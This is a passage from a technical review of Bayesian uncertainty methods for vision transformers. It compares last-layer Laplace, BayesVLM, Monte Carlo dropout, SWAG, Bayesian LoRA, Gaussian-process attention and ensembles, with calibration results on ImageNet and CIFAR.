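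With 1,000 classes, no exact formula gives the average of the softmax over Gaussian logits. Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, replaced the softmax with functions that are easier to average. One is the normal cumulative distribution function $\Phi$, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If the logit of class $c$ has mean $\mu_c$ and variance $v_c$, the prediction is

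$$p_c\approx\frac{\Phi\bigl(\mu_c/\sqrt{1+v_c}\bigr)}{\sum_k\Phi\bigl(\mu_k/\sqrt{1+v_k}\bigr)}.$$

They tested this on a small ViT with three ways of producing Gaussian logits: a last-layer Laplace approximation, a layer that learns the logit variances directly, and a last layer that approximates a Gaussian process. Each entry gives the NLL and then the accuracy on ImageNet.

| Source of the Gaussian logits | Softmax | Normal function | Sigmoid |
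|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.820, 79.6% | 0.796, 80.7% | 0.795, 80.1% |
| Learned variances | 0.871, 78.6% | 0.791, 80.5% | 0.882, 78.7% |
| Gaussian process layer | 0.867, 78.9% | 0.770, 80.7% | 0.812, 80.0% |

The normal function beats softmax in every row, but the posterior may not be the reason. Changing the output function also changed the training loss from cross-entropy to a separate yes-or-no loss for each class. Mucsányi and colleagues found that this new loss improves networks even without Gaussian logits. Their ViT results don't include an ordinary ViT or an ECE, so they don't show what the posterior adds. For a convolutional ResNet-50 with a Laplace last layer and sigmoid outputs, the formula gave an ECE of 1.0%, compared with 1.5% from 1,000 random draws of the logits.

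Some papers add a Bayesian last layer without measuring uncertainty. In *Frequency-Adaptive Discrete Cosine-ViT-ResNet Architecture for Sparse-Data Vision*, Kang and Zhang (2025) classified 50 wild animal species using about ten images of each, and reported only accuracy. Their system was 89.4% accurate, compared with 79.8% for a ViT-Base, but it also added a ResNet-50 and a learned frequency filter.

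### A posterior for CLIP

CLIP has an image encoder, often a ViT, and a text encoder. Each ends in a projection matrix that maps its output to a shared space. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's vector with the vectors of short class descriptions and chooses the class whose vector is most similar. This needs no training images for the new task.

*Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (Baumann, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced BayesVLM, which applies a Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation to the two projection matrices and leaves both encoders fixed. CLIP's training loss compares each image with all the texts in its batch, which breaks the usual assumption that training examples are independent. BayesVLM therefore uses separate models for images and texts, each with the other's vectors held fixed. It estimates the curvature once, from 327,000 image–text pairs, and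 uses it for every task.

With random projection matrices, the image vector $g$ and the text vector $h$ have means $\mu$ and variances $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. The expected cosine similarity is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(g,h)]\approx\frac{\sum_i\mu_{g,i}\,\mu_{h,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\mu_{g,i}^2+\sigma_{g,i}^2)}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(\mu_{h,i}^2+\sigma_{h,i}^2)}}.$$

Large variances for an image increase the denominator, so its similarities to all the classes shrink and its class probabilities move closer together. BayesVLM also calculates the variance of the similarity and uses it to lower the confidence further, much as in the two-class formula above.

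The following results are for a CLIP model with a ViT-Base image encoder and 32 × 32-pixel patches.

| Dataset | ECE, CLIP | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, BayesVLM | NLL, temperature scaling | NLL, BayesVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | 6.6% | 5.5% | 4.2% | 1.67 | 1.73 |
| Food-101 | 3.9% | 4.7% | 1.7% | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6.3% | 3.1% | 1.9% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
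| ImageNet-R | 5.2% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 11.5% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 1.46 | 1.44 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 8.7% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 1.11 | 1.12 |

BayesVLM matches temperature scaling on NLL and usually has a clearly lower ECE, with almost no change in accuracy. Averaging predictions over altered copies of each image gave higher accuracy than BayesVLM on four of the seven datasets, but a worse ECE on all seven.

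For the comparison with temperature scaling, Baumann and colleagues fitted the temperature on ImageNet's validation images and applied it to the other datasets, where it made the ECE worse on Food-101 and CIFAR-10. They also used ImageNet to choose how many training examples BayesVLM's curvature should represent, a setting similar to IVON's effective sample size, so neither method was tuned on the other datasets. The results therefore favour BayesVLM for a user with no labelled images from the new task. A user who has some could refit the temperature, but the study does not compare BayesVLM with that option.

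The data used to estimate the curvature also affects calibration. Using a different collection of image–text pairs lowered ECE on five datasets but raised it on SUN397 from 2.1% to 3.9%, which is higher than with temperature scaling.

A further experiment used the posterior to choose which images to label for fine-tuning. Models trained on these images generally did better than those trained on randomly chosen ones. This suggests that even a posterior over only the projection layers contains some useful information about what CLIP has not learned.

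### Monte Carlo dropout

During training, dropout sets each unit to zero with probability $p$ and divides the remaining units by $1-p$. Dropout is normally turned off for prediction, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and averages the predictions from several passes. Each pass amounts to drawing a network from a simple variational distribution.

The dropout rate determines how wide this distribution is. If a unit's output is the sum of terms $w_ix_i$, dropout gives it a variance of $\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i(w_ix_i)^2$. At a rate of 0.1, each term's standard deviation is one third of its size. The number of training images does not appear in the formula, so the relative width stays the same as the training set grows, whereas a true posterior would narrow.

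*Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes Monte Carlo dropout's uncertainty estimates as less well calibrated than those of ensembles, largely because they depend heavily on the dropout rate. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cites evidence that Monte Carlo dropout tends to give similar uncertainty for all inputs, even those far from the training data.

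Dropout has brought modest gains on transformers. It slightly improved the NLL of Kim and Hospedales's ViT-Large. On BEiT-3, it roughly halved the ECE but raised coverage less than IVON did.

A newer medical system uses dropout only to flag unstable predictions. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) describes a ViT with 21 million weights that processes each image 30 times at a dropout rate of 0.1. The spread of the 30 results measures uncertainty, and one more pass with dropout off produces the prediction. The spread can help users decide which images to check, but it doesn't change how well calibrated the prediction's stated probability is.

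### SWAG

SWAG, short for stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian, builds a distribution from the path that the weights take during training. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, introduced it. One continues training a network with SGD at a learning rate high enough to keep the weights moving, and saves them at intervals. Their average becomes the Gaussian's mean. Their spread provides a variance for every weight, and the most recent deviations from the average provide some of the correlations:

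$$\theta\sim\mathcal{N}\Bigl(\theta_{\text{average}},\ \tfrac12\bigl(\Sigma_{\text{diagonal}}+\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}\bigr)\Bigr).$$

For ViT-Base, the averages and 20 saved deviations would take about 7.6 gigabytes.

Maddox and colleagues found that SWAG did well on calibration compared with Monte Carlo dropout, a Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation and temperature scaling, but their study predates the ViT. *Uncertainty-Aware Natural Language Inference with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2023) applied SWAG to text models and notes that it can start from any pretrained network, so it would be easy to add to a ViT. However, SWAG's theoretical justification concerns the path SGD takes, and transformers usually train with Adam. Good results on convolutional and text models are therefore only indirect evidence for ViTs.

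### Random normalisation layers

A method called ABNN makes the normalisation layers random and leaves the large weight matrices alone. Franchi, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Make Me a BNN*, start from a trained network and replace each normalisation layer with

$$\frac{h-\text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}\times\gamma(1+\epsilon)+\beta,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

The method then retrains only the scales $\gamma$ and shifts $\beta$ for a few passes through the data. These make up about 38,000 of ViT-Base's 86 million parameters. It does this three or four times, each time giving extra weight to a random set of classes so that the resulting versions differ. The final prediction averages over the versions and over several draws of $\epsilon$.

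This is only loosely Bayesian, because the noise always has a standard deviation equal to the size of $\gamma$, and training minimises an ordinary loss instead of fitting the width of a posterior.

| Method, ViT on ImageNet | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 80.0% | 5.2% |
| Ensemble | 81.7% | 13.5% |
| Laplace approximation | 81.0% | 10.8% |
| ABNN | 80.6% | 4.3% |

ABNN has the lowest ECE, but the comparison has problems. The Laplace version is a full point more accurate than the single network, although a Gaussian around the same weights should hardly change the accuracy, so the two may not have started from the same network. The high ECEs of the ensemble and the Laplace version would make sense if the original networks were underconfident, because averaging would lower their confidence further. Temperature scaling could correct underconfidence, but the table does not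 include it. In Hekler and colleagues' study, it lowered the ECE of a different ViT-Base by more than ABNN does here.

### Bayesian LoRA

LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and learns an addition $BA$, where $A$ has only $r$ rows and $B$ only $r$ columns. For a 768 × 768 matrix with $r=8$, LoRA learns 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. Bayesian LoRA puts the posterior on $A$, $B$ or both, as *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) describes. This posterior can introduce randomness throughout the network, unlike a last-layer posterior.

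*BaRA* (2026) lists LoRA versions of most of the methods already described. Laplace-LoRA fits a Gaussian after fine-tuning, BLoB learns means and variances during fine-tuning, and others use SWAG or train several adapters. Most of the evidence comes from language models. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) reports that Laplace-LoRA and BLoB do not improve accuracy much and trade accuracy against calibration. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) found the same trade-off on a language model with 7 billion weights. BLoB was better calibrated than the paper's own method but less accurate on almost every task. In *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), ECE improved most under distribution shift, while corrections after training still worked for small shifts.

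For images, Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026), in *BaLoRA*, fine-tuned a ViT-Large with random entries in $A$:

$$A_{ij}=\theta_{ij}+\sqrt{\alpha(x)}\,|\theta_{ij}|\,\epsilon_{ij},\qquad \epsilon_{ij}\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

A small extra network computes the noise level $\alpha(x)$ from the layer's input. The noise passes through only $r$ numbers before $B$ expands it, so the program can draw $r$ random values per input instead of a random matrix. Users can turn the noise off and merge the adapter into $W_0$, which makes prediction as fast as with an ordinary network.

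BaLoRA had the lowest ECE on two of four image datasets and the second lowest on the other two, compared with the ordinary adapters LoRA and DoRA. DoRA is a variant of LoRA that learns the size and direction of the weight update separately. BaLoRA also departs from Bayes' rule, because its distribution over $A$ changes with the test image. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior depends on the training data and is the same for every test image.

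### Fine-tuning with very few images

A ViT fine-tuned on a few images per class can be severely underconfident. In *Be Confident in What You Know*, Pandey, Pyakurel and Yu (2024) adapted a pretrained ViT to CIFAR-100 with ten images per class, training only a few added input vectors and a new head. The adapted model was 80.7% accurate, but its ECE was 50%, which implies an average confidence of about 30%.

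Bayesian parameter-efficient fine-tuning does not put a posterior on the weights. The head outputs an amount of evidence $e_i\ge0$ for each class, and a standard version of this approach predicts $p_i=(e_i+1)/\sum_j(e_j+1)$. With 100 classes, the +1 terms add 100 to the denominator, so a class with evidence of 5 gets a probability of only 6/105, or about 0.06, even if all the other classes have no evidence.

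Pandey and colleagues replace the added one with

$$K\left(\frac{e_i-e_{\min}}{e_{\min}}\right)^m,$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $e_{\min}$ is the smallest evidence for any class. Classes with little evidence now get almost no addition and the leading class gets a large one. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. The full method also averages several such models, trained with different penalties for evidence on wrong classes.

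| ECE on CIFAR-100 | 1 image per class | 2 images | 5 images | 10 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 39.3% | 49.4% | 51.7% | 50.1% |
| With temperature scaling | 9.2% | 7.4% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Adjusted evidence, one model | 7.7% | 8.0% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Full method | 6.7% | 5.6% | 3.6% | 3.1% |

Temperature scaling alone removes most of the error, and a single model with adjusted evidence does about as well. The full method does better, but it averages several models while the temperature-scaled baseline uses one. The full method also raises accuracy to 83.0% at ten images per class. Averaging over a posterior without correcting the confidence would not have solved this problem.

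### Uncertainty about the features

Franchi and colleagues object that last-layer methods use only high-level features, while signs of an unfamiliar image often appear in earlier layers. The mathematics partly supports this objection. Let $\phi(x)$ be the vector that enters the last layer. Under a Kronecker-factored posterior, the covariance of the logits is $\bigl(\phi(x)^{\top}\tilde A^{-1}\phi(x)\bigr)\tilde B^{-1}$, where $\tilde A$ and $\tilde B$ are the two small curvature matrices with the prior included. The variance grows when $\phi(x)$ points in a direction that was rare in training, so a last-layer posterior can assign higher uncertainty to unusual features. But if the ViT maps a normal X-ray and one with a strange artefact to the same $\phi(x)$, both get the same prediction and uncertainty, even though networks with different earlier layers might have distinguished them.

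In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) studied partially stochastic networks, in which only some weights are random. They proved that a sufficiently wide network with only $n$ random biases can approximate any continuous distribution over $n$ outputs arbitrarily closely. Across four inference methods and eight datasets, they found no systematic benefit from making every weight random. In a small regression example, a Markov chain over the first hidden layer alone represented uncertainty as well as one over all the weights, and training was about seven times faster.

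This is a good argument against requiring a posterior over all the weights, but a weaker one for a posterior over only the last layer. The theorem requires randomness before the last layer. Sharma and colleagues exempt classification, because a network with fixed weights can already output any set of class probabilities. But that doesn't mean the training data are sufficient to determine the network's features. In their experiments, the best choice of random layers also varied with the inference method. Methods such as ABNN and Bayesian LoRA fit their argument better than last-layer methods do, since they use few random numbers but can place them at every depth.

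Cinquin and colleagues' experiments with a small ViT provide some direct evidence. Variational inference failed with a posterior over all the weights, but the model learned to classify MNIST digits when only the first attention layer had a posterior. A Laplace approximation over the last layer did almost as well as one over all the weights. However, the test digits resembled the training digits, so the experiments did not cover unfamiliar images, where earlier layers should matter most.

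## Is it better to model uncertainty in the attention than in the weights?

Making the attention random avoids the collapse that Cinquin and colleagues saw when they put a Gaussian over all the weights of a small ViT. It has clearly improved calibration over badly calibrated baselines, but its advantage over Monte Carlo dropout and temperature scaling mostly disappeared once the networks were better trained. Most versions also change the attention formula, so they cannot start from a standard pretrained ViT.

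The motive for modeling uncertainty in the attention is that standard priors over the weights do not reliably express people's beliefs about predictions, such as that an untrained classifier should be unsure. Randomness closer to the output has a more predictable effect. When Cinquin and colleagues sampled from the priors of their random-attention models, the predictions were close to uniform, as they should be before training.

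### Random attention weights

A Dirichlet distribution produces random lists of positive numbers that add up to one, just like the rows of the attention matrix $A$. Cinquin and colleagues therefore replaced each row $A_i$ with a draw centred on it:

$$\tilde A_i\sim\mathrm{Dirichlet}(aA_i),\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\tilde A_{ij})=\frac{A_{ij}(1-A_{ij})}{a+1}.$$

A higher sharpness $a$ means less noise in the attention. If a patch has an attention value of 0.7, its standard deviation is 0.14 when $a=10$ and 0.014 when $a=1{,}000$. The model learns $a$ by variational inference, while each weight in the matrices that produce $A$ has one fixed value.

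To sample a row, the computer draws a number from a Gamma distribution for each patch and divides each number by their sum. A Gamma draw has no simple form like $m+s\epsilon$, so its gradient is harder to compute. The method finds the gradient by holding the draw at the same percentile of the distribution and calculating how far it moves when the distribution's parameter changes.

Cinquin and colleagues also tested Gaussian attention, which makes the scores random before the softmax. On MNIST, both Gaussian and Dirichlet attention learned the task, but neither improved calibration over ordinary training. Gaussian attention was 97.9% accurate with an ECE of 2.3% and an NLL of 0.072, almost the same as ordinary training (97.9%, 2.2% and 0.074). Dirichlet attention was slightly worse, at 97.4%, 3.1% and 0.105.

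Dirichlet attention had the best log-likelihood on two synthetic regression tasks. But on one of them, the error in its predicted variance was 0.43, compared with 0.014 for ordinary training, so the better score did not come from better estimates of the noise. The method is also limited by using one value of $a$ to set the noise level for every image, though letting the noise level depend on the input brought no systematic improvement.

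### Attention as a Gaussian process

*Calibrating Transformers via Sparse Gaussian Processes* (Chen and Li, 2023) derives a noise level that depends on how familiar each patch is. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its kernel $K(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the function's values at $x$ and $x'$. Similar inputs have a high covariance, so learning the value at one reduces the uncertainty at the others.

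An exact Gaussian process has to invert a matrix with one row per training example. A sparse one summarises the data with a few inducing points $Z$. If the function's values at these points have mean $m_u$ and covariance $S$, its values at inputs $X$ have

$$\text{mean}=K_{XZ}K_{ZZ}^{-1}m_u,\qquad \text{covariance}=K_{XX}+K_{XZ}K_{ZZ}^{-1}(S-K_{ZZ})K_{ZZ}^{-1}K_{ZX}.$$

Kernel attention replaces the softmax with a kernel, so its output is $K_{qk}v$. This equals the mean above if the queries $q$ are the inputs, the keys $k$ are the inducing points and the values $v$ are $K_{ZZ}^{-1}m_u$. Kernel attention therefore already computes the mean of a sparse Gaussian process, and the same theory gives a variance. For images, Chen and Li used a kernel whose value decreases as the distance between query and key grows.

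Using the covariance formula directly would be slow. The keys change with every image, so each head would have to invert a new matrix with as many rows as there are patches. Chen and Li therefore added a small set of global keys, which the network learns in training and uses for all images. With the subscript $g$ for global keys and $a$ for the image's own keys, each head has

$$m=K_{qa}v_a-K_{qg}K_{gg}^{-1}K_{ga}v_a+K_{qg}v_g,$$

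$$\Sigma=K_{qq}+K_{qg}K_{gg}^{-1}(S_g-K_{gg})K_{gg}^{-1}K_{gq}.$$

The first term of the mean is ordinary kernel attention. The second removes the part that the global keys can represent, and the third puts learned values in its place. The covariance uses only the global keys, so the program can invert $K_{gg}$ once and reuse it.

With a single global key, a maximum kernel value of 1 and $S_g=0.1$, a query whose similarity to the key is $k$ has variance $1-0.9k^2$. The variance is 0.1 for a query identical to the key, 0.78 for one with similarity 0.5, and 1 for an unrelated one. A patch unlike anything the global keys summarise therefore gets a noisier output.

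Each head samples its output from this Gaussian and passes it to the next layer, and the classifier averages ten complete passes. Training maximises an evidence lower bound with a KL penalty for every head. The remaining matrices have fixed values and act as kernel parameters. This weakens the original motive because, as Chen and Li acknowledge, nobody knows what prior such a learned kernel represents.

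The method, called SGPA, is also slower than Monte Carlo dropout. With 32 global keys per head, SGPA took 0.99 seconds to predict 200 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 0.23 for dropout with the same number of samples. One pass through the training data took 139 seconds, compared with 31 for dropout. Using 16 global keys reduced SGPA's times to 0.81 and 109 seconds with little loss of performance.

### Results on CIFAR

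Chen and Li trained five- or six-layer ViTs from scratch on 45,000 CIFAR images, using 4 × 4-pixel patches. Every method in the table except the first uses kernel attention.

| Method, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Accuracy, augmented | ECE, augmented | NLL, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 74.4% | 27.0% | 2.29 | 89.0% | 15.3% | 0.61 |
| Kernel attention | 78.1% | 20.8% | 1.34 | 84.4% | 4.1% | 0.47 |
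| With temperature scaling | 78.1% | 13.6% | 0.83 | 84.4% | 3.3% | 0.46 |
| Variational inference on weights | 72.0% | 3.3% | 0.80 | 69.7% | 4.3% | 0.86 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 79.1% | 8.0% | 0.78 | 84.4% | 1.2% | 0.45 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 77.5% | 7.1% | 0.72 | 84.5% | 2.8% | 0.46 |
| SGPA | 77.9% | 5.9% | 0.70 | 84.8% | 0.9% | 0.45 |
| Ensemble | 82.4% | 5.0% | 0.69 | 86.5% | 0.8% | 0.41 |
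| Ensemble of SGPA networks | 81.7% | 1.8% | 0.57 | 86.9% | 0.7% | 0.39 |

Without augmentation, SGPA has the best NLL of any single model and a much lower ECE than kernel attention alone. With augmentation, its NLL is almost the same as dropout's, and its ECE on CIFAR-100 is 3.6%, worse than dropout (2.3%) and temperature scaling (3.0%).

Changing the attention formula also lowered accuracy. With augmentation, the ordinary softmax ViT was 89.0% accurate, about four points better than SGPA. It was poorly calibrated, but Chen and Li did not report its calibration after temperature scaling. On the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the softmax ViT was 65.0% accurate and SGPA was 57.1% accurate.

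Augmentation improved calibration on those corrupted images more than the Gaussian process did. Without augmentation, the ECE was 43.6% for kernel attention, 28.3% for dropout and 25.6% for SGPA. With augmentation, it fell to 20.9%, 15.5% and 14.2%, respectively. Plain kernel attention with augmentation was better calibrated than SGPA without it.

These results show only that modelling uncertainty in the attention works better than an older form of variational inference over the weights, which underfitted badly. Chen and Li's study predates IVON, which trains large transformers without this loss of accuracy.

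### Letting queries and keys differ

In an ordinary ViT, queries and keys come from different matrices, so one patch can attend strongly to a second that attends only weakly to the first. A covariance has to be symmetric, so SGPA uses the same matrix for queries and keys. *Self-Attention through Kernel-Eigen Pair Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2024) removed this restriction with a method called KEP-SVGP.

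KEP-SVGP factors the asymmetric kernel matrix by singular value decomposition, $K_{qk}=H_e\Lambda H_r^{\top}$, where $\Lambda$ is diagonal. The products

$$K_{qk}K_{qk}^{\top}=H_e\Lambda^2H_e^{\top},\qquad K_{qk}^{\top}K_{qk}=H_r\Lambda^2H_r^{\top}$$

are both symmetric, so each can serve as the covariance of a Gaussian process. The layer draws from both processes and combines the results by addition or concatenation. It keeps only the $s$ largest singular values, and inverting a diagonal matrix takes just $s$ divisions.

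### Rebuilding a trained transformer

SGPA and KEP-SVGP give each attention layer its own Gaussian process. Dao, Pham and colleagues argue in *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration* (2026) that this loses the relations a network learns between its layers during training. Their method, DIRECTOR, replaces the layers of a trained transformer with one small transformer block that runs repeatedly.

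DIRECTOR first regroups the trained network so that each step ends with an attention block. If $X_t$ is the set of patch vectors with $t$ steps left, the new block learns a Gaussian for the next set:

$$q_\theta(X_{t-1}\mid X_t)=\mathcal N\bigl(m_\theta(X_t,t),\ \sigma_\theta(X_t,t)\bigr).$$

The new block takes the step number $t$ as an extra input, so the same weights can imitate every layer. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, reuse one network in the same way. The new block is trained to match the original network's mean and spread at each step and to classify the images correctly, while the original network stays frozen. At prediction time, the block produces random features step by step, and a classification head turns the final ones into probabilities.

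When Dao and colleagues start from an ordinary ViT, they leave out the part of the loss that imitates spread, because an ordinary ViT has none. The amount of randomness then depends only on what helps classification, not on a posterior.

They compared these methods on seven-layer ViTs with about 6 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. The last two columns are averages over all types and severities of corruption in CIFAR-10-C.

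| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 83.8% | 12.5% | 1.09 | 69.7% | 24.3% |
| ViT with temperature scaling | 83.8% | 9.2% | 0.66 | not reported | not reported |
| Last-layer Laplace | 83.8% | 8.2% | 0.61 | 69.6% | 17.5% |
| SGPA | 75.6% | 1.9% | 0.71 | 57.7% | 12.5% |
| KEP-SVGP, last layer | 84.5% | 10.9% | 0.82 | 69.9% | 22.1% |
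| KEP-SVGP, all layers | 82.7% | 7.0% | 0.59 | 59.6% | 21.8% |
| DIRECTOR, from ViT | 85.7% | 9.7% | 0.69 | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| DIRECTOR, from KEP-SVGP in all layers | 84.7% | 5.2% | 0.48 | 68.1% | 22.2% |

Using KEP-SVGP in all layers nearly halves the ViT's ECE on clean images but lowers its accuracy on corrupted ones by ten points. DIRECTOR recovers most of that accuracy and has the best NLL on clean images. On corrupted images, a last-layer Laplace approximation is more accurate and better calibrated than either version of DIRECTOR, although it changes only the final layer.

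Part of DIRECTOR's gain does not come from modeling uncertainty. Its block has only 2.7 million weights, and training the same kind of block to copy the ViT's predictions by ordinary knowledge distillation raised accuracy from 83.8% to 84.8%. Starting from the ordinary ViT, DIRECTOR reached 85.7%.

Temperature scaling does not remove DIRECTOR's advantage in this study. With a fitted temperature for each model, the ECE was 9.2% for the ViT and 5.7% for the version of DIRECTOR built from it. But 9.2% is surprisingly high, given Guo and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10. Chen and Li's temperature-scaled network also had a high ECE without augmentation, 13.6%. Either these small transformers have errors that one temperature cannot correct, or the fitting worked poorly. Either way, a well-pretrained ViT would be a harder baseline to beat.

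### Pretrained networks and larger images

Chen and Li did not use pretraining, partly because it takes a lot of computation and partly because no existing pretrained network used their kernel. Similarly, no KEP-SVGP weights were publicly available, so Dao and colleagues had to train their own networks. Using a Gaussian process only in the last layer, as in PLEX, avoids this problem because it leaves the attention layers unchanged.

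DIRECTOR can start from an ordinary pretrained network. Dao and colleagues applied it to a ViT-Base pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The ECE fell from 18.0% to 1.6% and the NLL from 0.256 to 0.112, but accuracy also fell from 97.9% to 97.2%, which means about a third more errors.

The original ECE of 18% is misleading here. A model that is right 97.9% of the time can hardly be overconfident, so this ECE means it is severely underconfident, with an average confidence of at most about 84%. Temperature scaling could have removed much of this error, but the comparison does not include it. Averaging random predictions would tend to lower confidence further, so it cannot explain the improvement. The improvement more likely came from training a new network with a classification loss, as DIRECTOR did.

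Larger images create a separate problem of cost. Inverting an attention kernel for the 197 vectors in ViT-Base takes on the order of 7.6 million operations per head, and the number grows with the cube of the sequence length. Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention*, approximate the kernel with $M$ random sine and cosine features:

$$K(q,k)\approx\phi(q)^{\top}\phi(k).$$

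The layer then inverts only an $M\times M$ matrix, so its computation grows linearly with the number of patches. A second version lets queries and keys differ. Mahfoozi and colleagues report better calibration at similar accuracy on image and text benchmarks. However, they set the variational distribution over the random frequencies equal to the prior and learn both together. The KL penalty on the frequencies is then zero, so nothing in the training objective keeps their distribution from becoming too narrow.

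Neither Chen and Li nor Dao and colleagues tested classification on ImageNet. The largest image classifier in the two studies is the ViT-Base that DIRECTOR rebuilt, which had only ten classes. Dao and colleagues note that their replacement block must grow with the original network, and they leave very large and very deep models to future work.

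## Do Bayesian vision transformers beat ensembles?

Most of the studies described so far compare a Bayesian ViT with a single network. The case for a posterior is weaker against an ensemble. At least six studies have compared the two on image tasks, and the ensemble was more accurate in all six, although the posterior sometimes had a lower ECE. None of the six gave both methods the same computation, pretraining and temperature scaling.

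### Why ensembles are the standard rival

An ensemble needs only several ordinary training runs from different random starting weights, with no prior, special optimiser or curvature matrix. Each run tends to end at a different peak of the posterior, so the networks make different mistakes, and averaging their predictions corrects some of them. In Ashukha and colleagues' experiments with convolutional networks, an ensemble of a few networks did as well as most other methods did with dozens of predictions.

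If an ensemble finds several peaks and a Gaussian posterior describes the region around one peak, combining them should work better than either. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, tested this idea by replacing each of an ensemble's $K$ fixed networks with a distribution around it:

$$q(\theta)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\delta(\theta-\theta_k)\quad\longrightarrow\quad q(\theta)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}q_k(\theta).$$

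Here $\delta(\theta-\theta_k)$ puts all the probability on the weights $\theta_k$ of one trained network, and $q_k$ spreads the probability around those weights. The models were convolutional image classifiers, a small text transformer and a graph network for molecules, each trained 30 times. The distributions $q_k$ came from SWAG, a last-layer Laplace approximation and a more flexible version of the Laplace approximation.

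For a single network, adding a distribution nearly always improved the log-likelihood on familiar data. With 20 networks, the plain ensemble did better in almost every case. SWAG's average rank among five methods across the datasets worsened from 1.4 for one network to 3.1 for ensembles of 20, while that of plain networks improved from 4.6 to 2.2. A large ensemble apparently already provides most of what a posterior around one network adds.

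Ensembling Bayesian models can still help when each model's posterior is weak. In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, a 2026 paper on low-rank variational inference, an ensemble of five Bayesian text transformers was much better calibrated than one alone and competitive with an ordinary ensemble, though the result comes from a single run.

### Copies of one pretrained network

Fine-tuned ViT ensembles usually start from a single pretrained network, so all their members begin with the same pretrained weights. For text models, *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) lists the remaining differences between runs as the starting weights of the new head, the order of the training examples and the units that dropout removes. These differences rarely move the networks far from their common start, and ensembling the networks tends to help only marginally.

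Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, measured how shared pretraining affects ensembles, using a convolutional ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned five copies of one pretrained network and compared them with five networks that were pretrained separately. On CIFAR-100, a single network was 84.5% accurate, the ensemble with shared pretraining 85.7%, and the ensemble with separate pretraining 86.8%. Sharing the pretraining lost about half of the gain from ensembling. On SUN397, a set of scene photographs, the ensemble was 62.2% accurate with shared pretraining and 64.7% with separate pretraining.

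The individual networks were equally accurate in both ensembles, so the difference came from diversity. Two networks with shared pretraining disagreed on about 9% of the CIFAR-100 test images, compared with about 13% for two with separate pretraining.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues also tested networks whose weights lay on the straight line between two ensemble members. With shared pretraining, accuracy did not drop significantly anywhere along the line, so the members occupy the same low-loss region, or basin. A higher learning rate can push them out of the basin, but they then lose the benefit of pretraining. The members disagreed almost as much as separately pretrained networks, but their average accuracy fell to 82.0%. Experiments with a small Swin transformer gave broadly similar results.

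*Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) likewise found that, with few training images, varying the pretraining produced better ensembles than varying the fine-tuning. *LoRA-Ensemble* (Halbheer, Mühlematter and colleagues, 2024) found that 16 copies of a pretrained ViT stayed close to their starting weights when fine-tuned on photographs of skin lesions. Adding noise to those starting weights brought no further benefit.

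The members of an ensemble fine-tuned from one ViT all start from the same pretrained weights, so they cover much the same region of weight space as a posterior around that ViT. Such an ensemble is a weaker baseline than one whose members are pretrained separately, but few users could afford to pretrain several ViTs.

### How BatchEnsemble shares weights

BatchEnsemble reduces the cost of storing an ensemble by giving all its members one shared weight matrix $W$. Member $i$ has two vectors of its own, $r_i$ and $s_i$, and uses the matrix

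$$W_i=W\circ(r_is_i^{\top}),$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. The weight in row $a$ and column $b$ is multiplied by the $a$-th entry of $r_i$ and the $b$-th entry of $s_i$. For example, with $r=(1,2)$ and $s=(1,0.5)$,

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix}\circ\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\2&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0.5\\0&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The program never has to build $W_i$, because

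$$W_ix=r_i\circ\bigl(W(s_i\circ x)\bigr).$$

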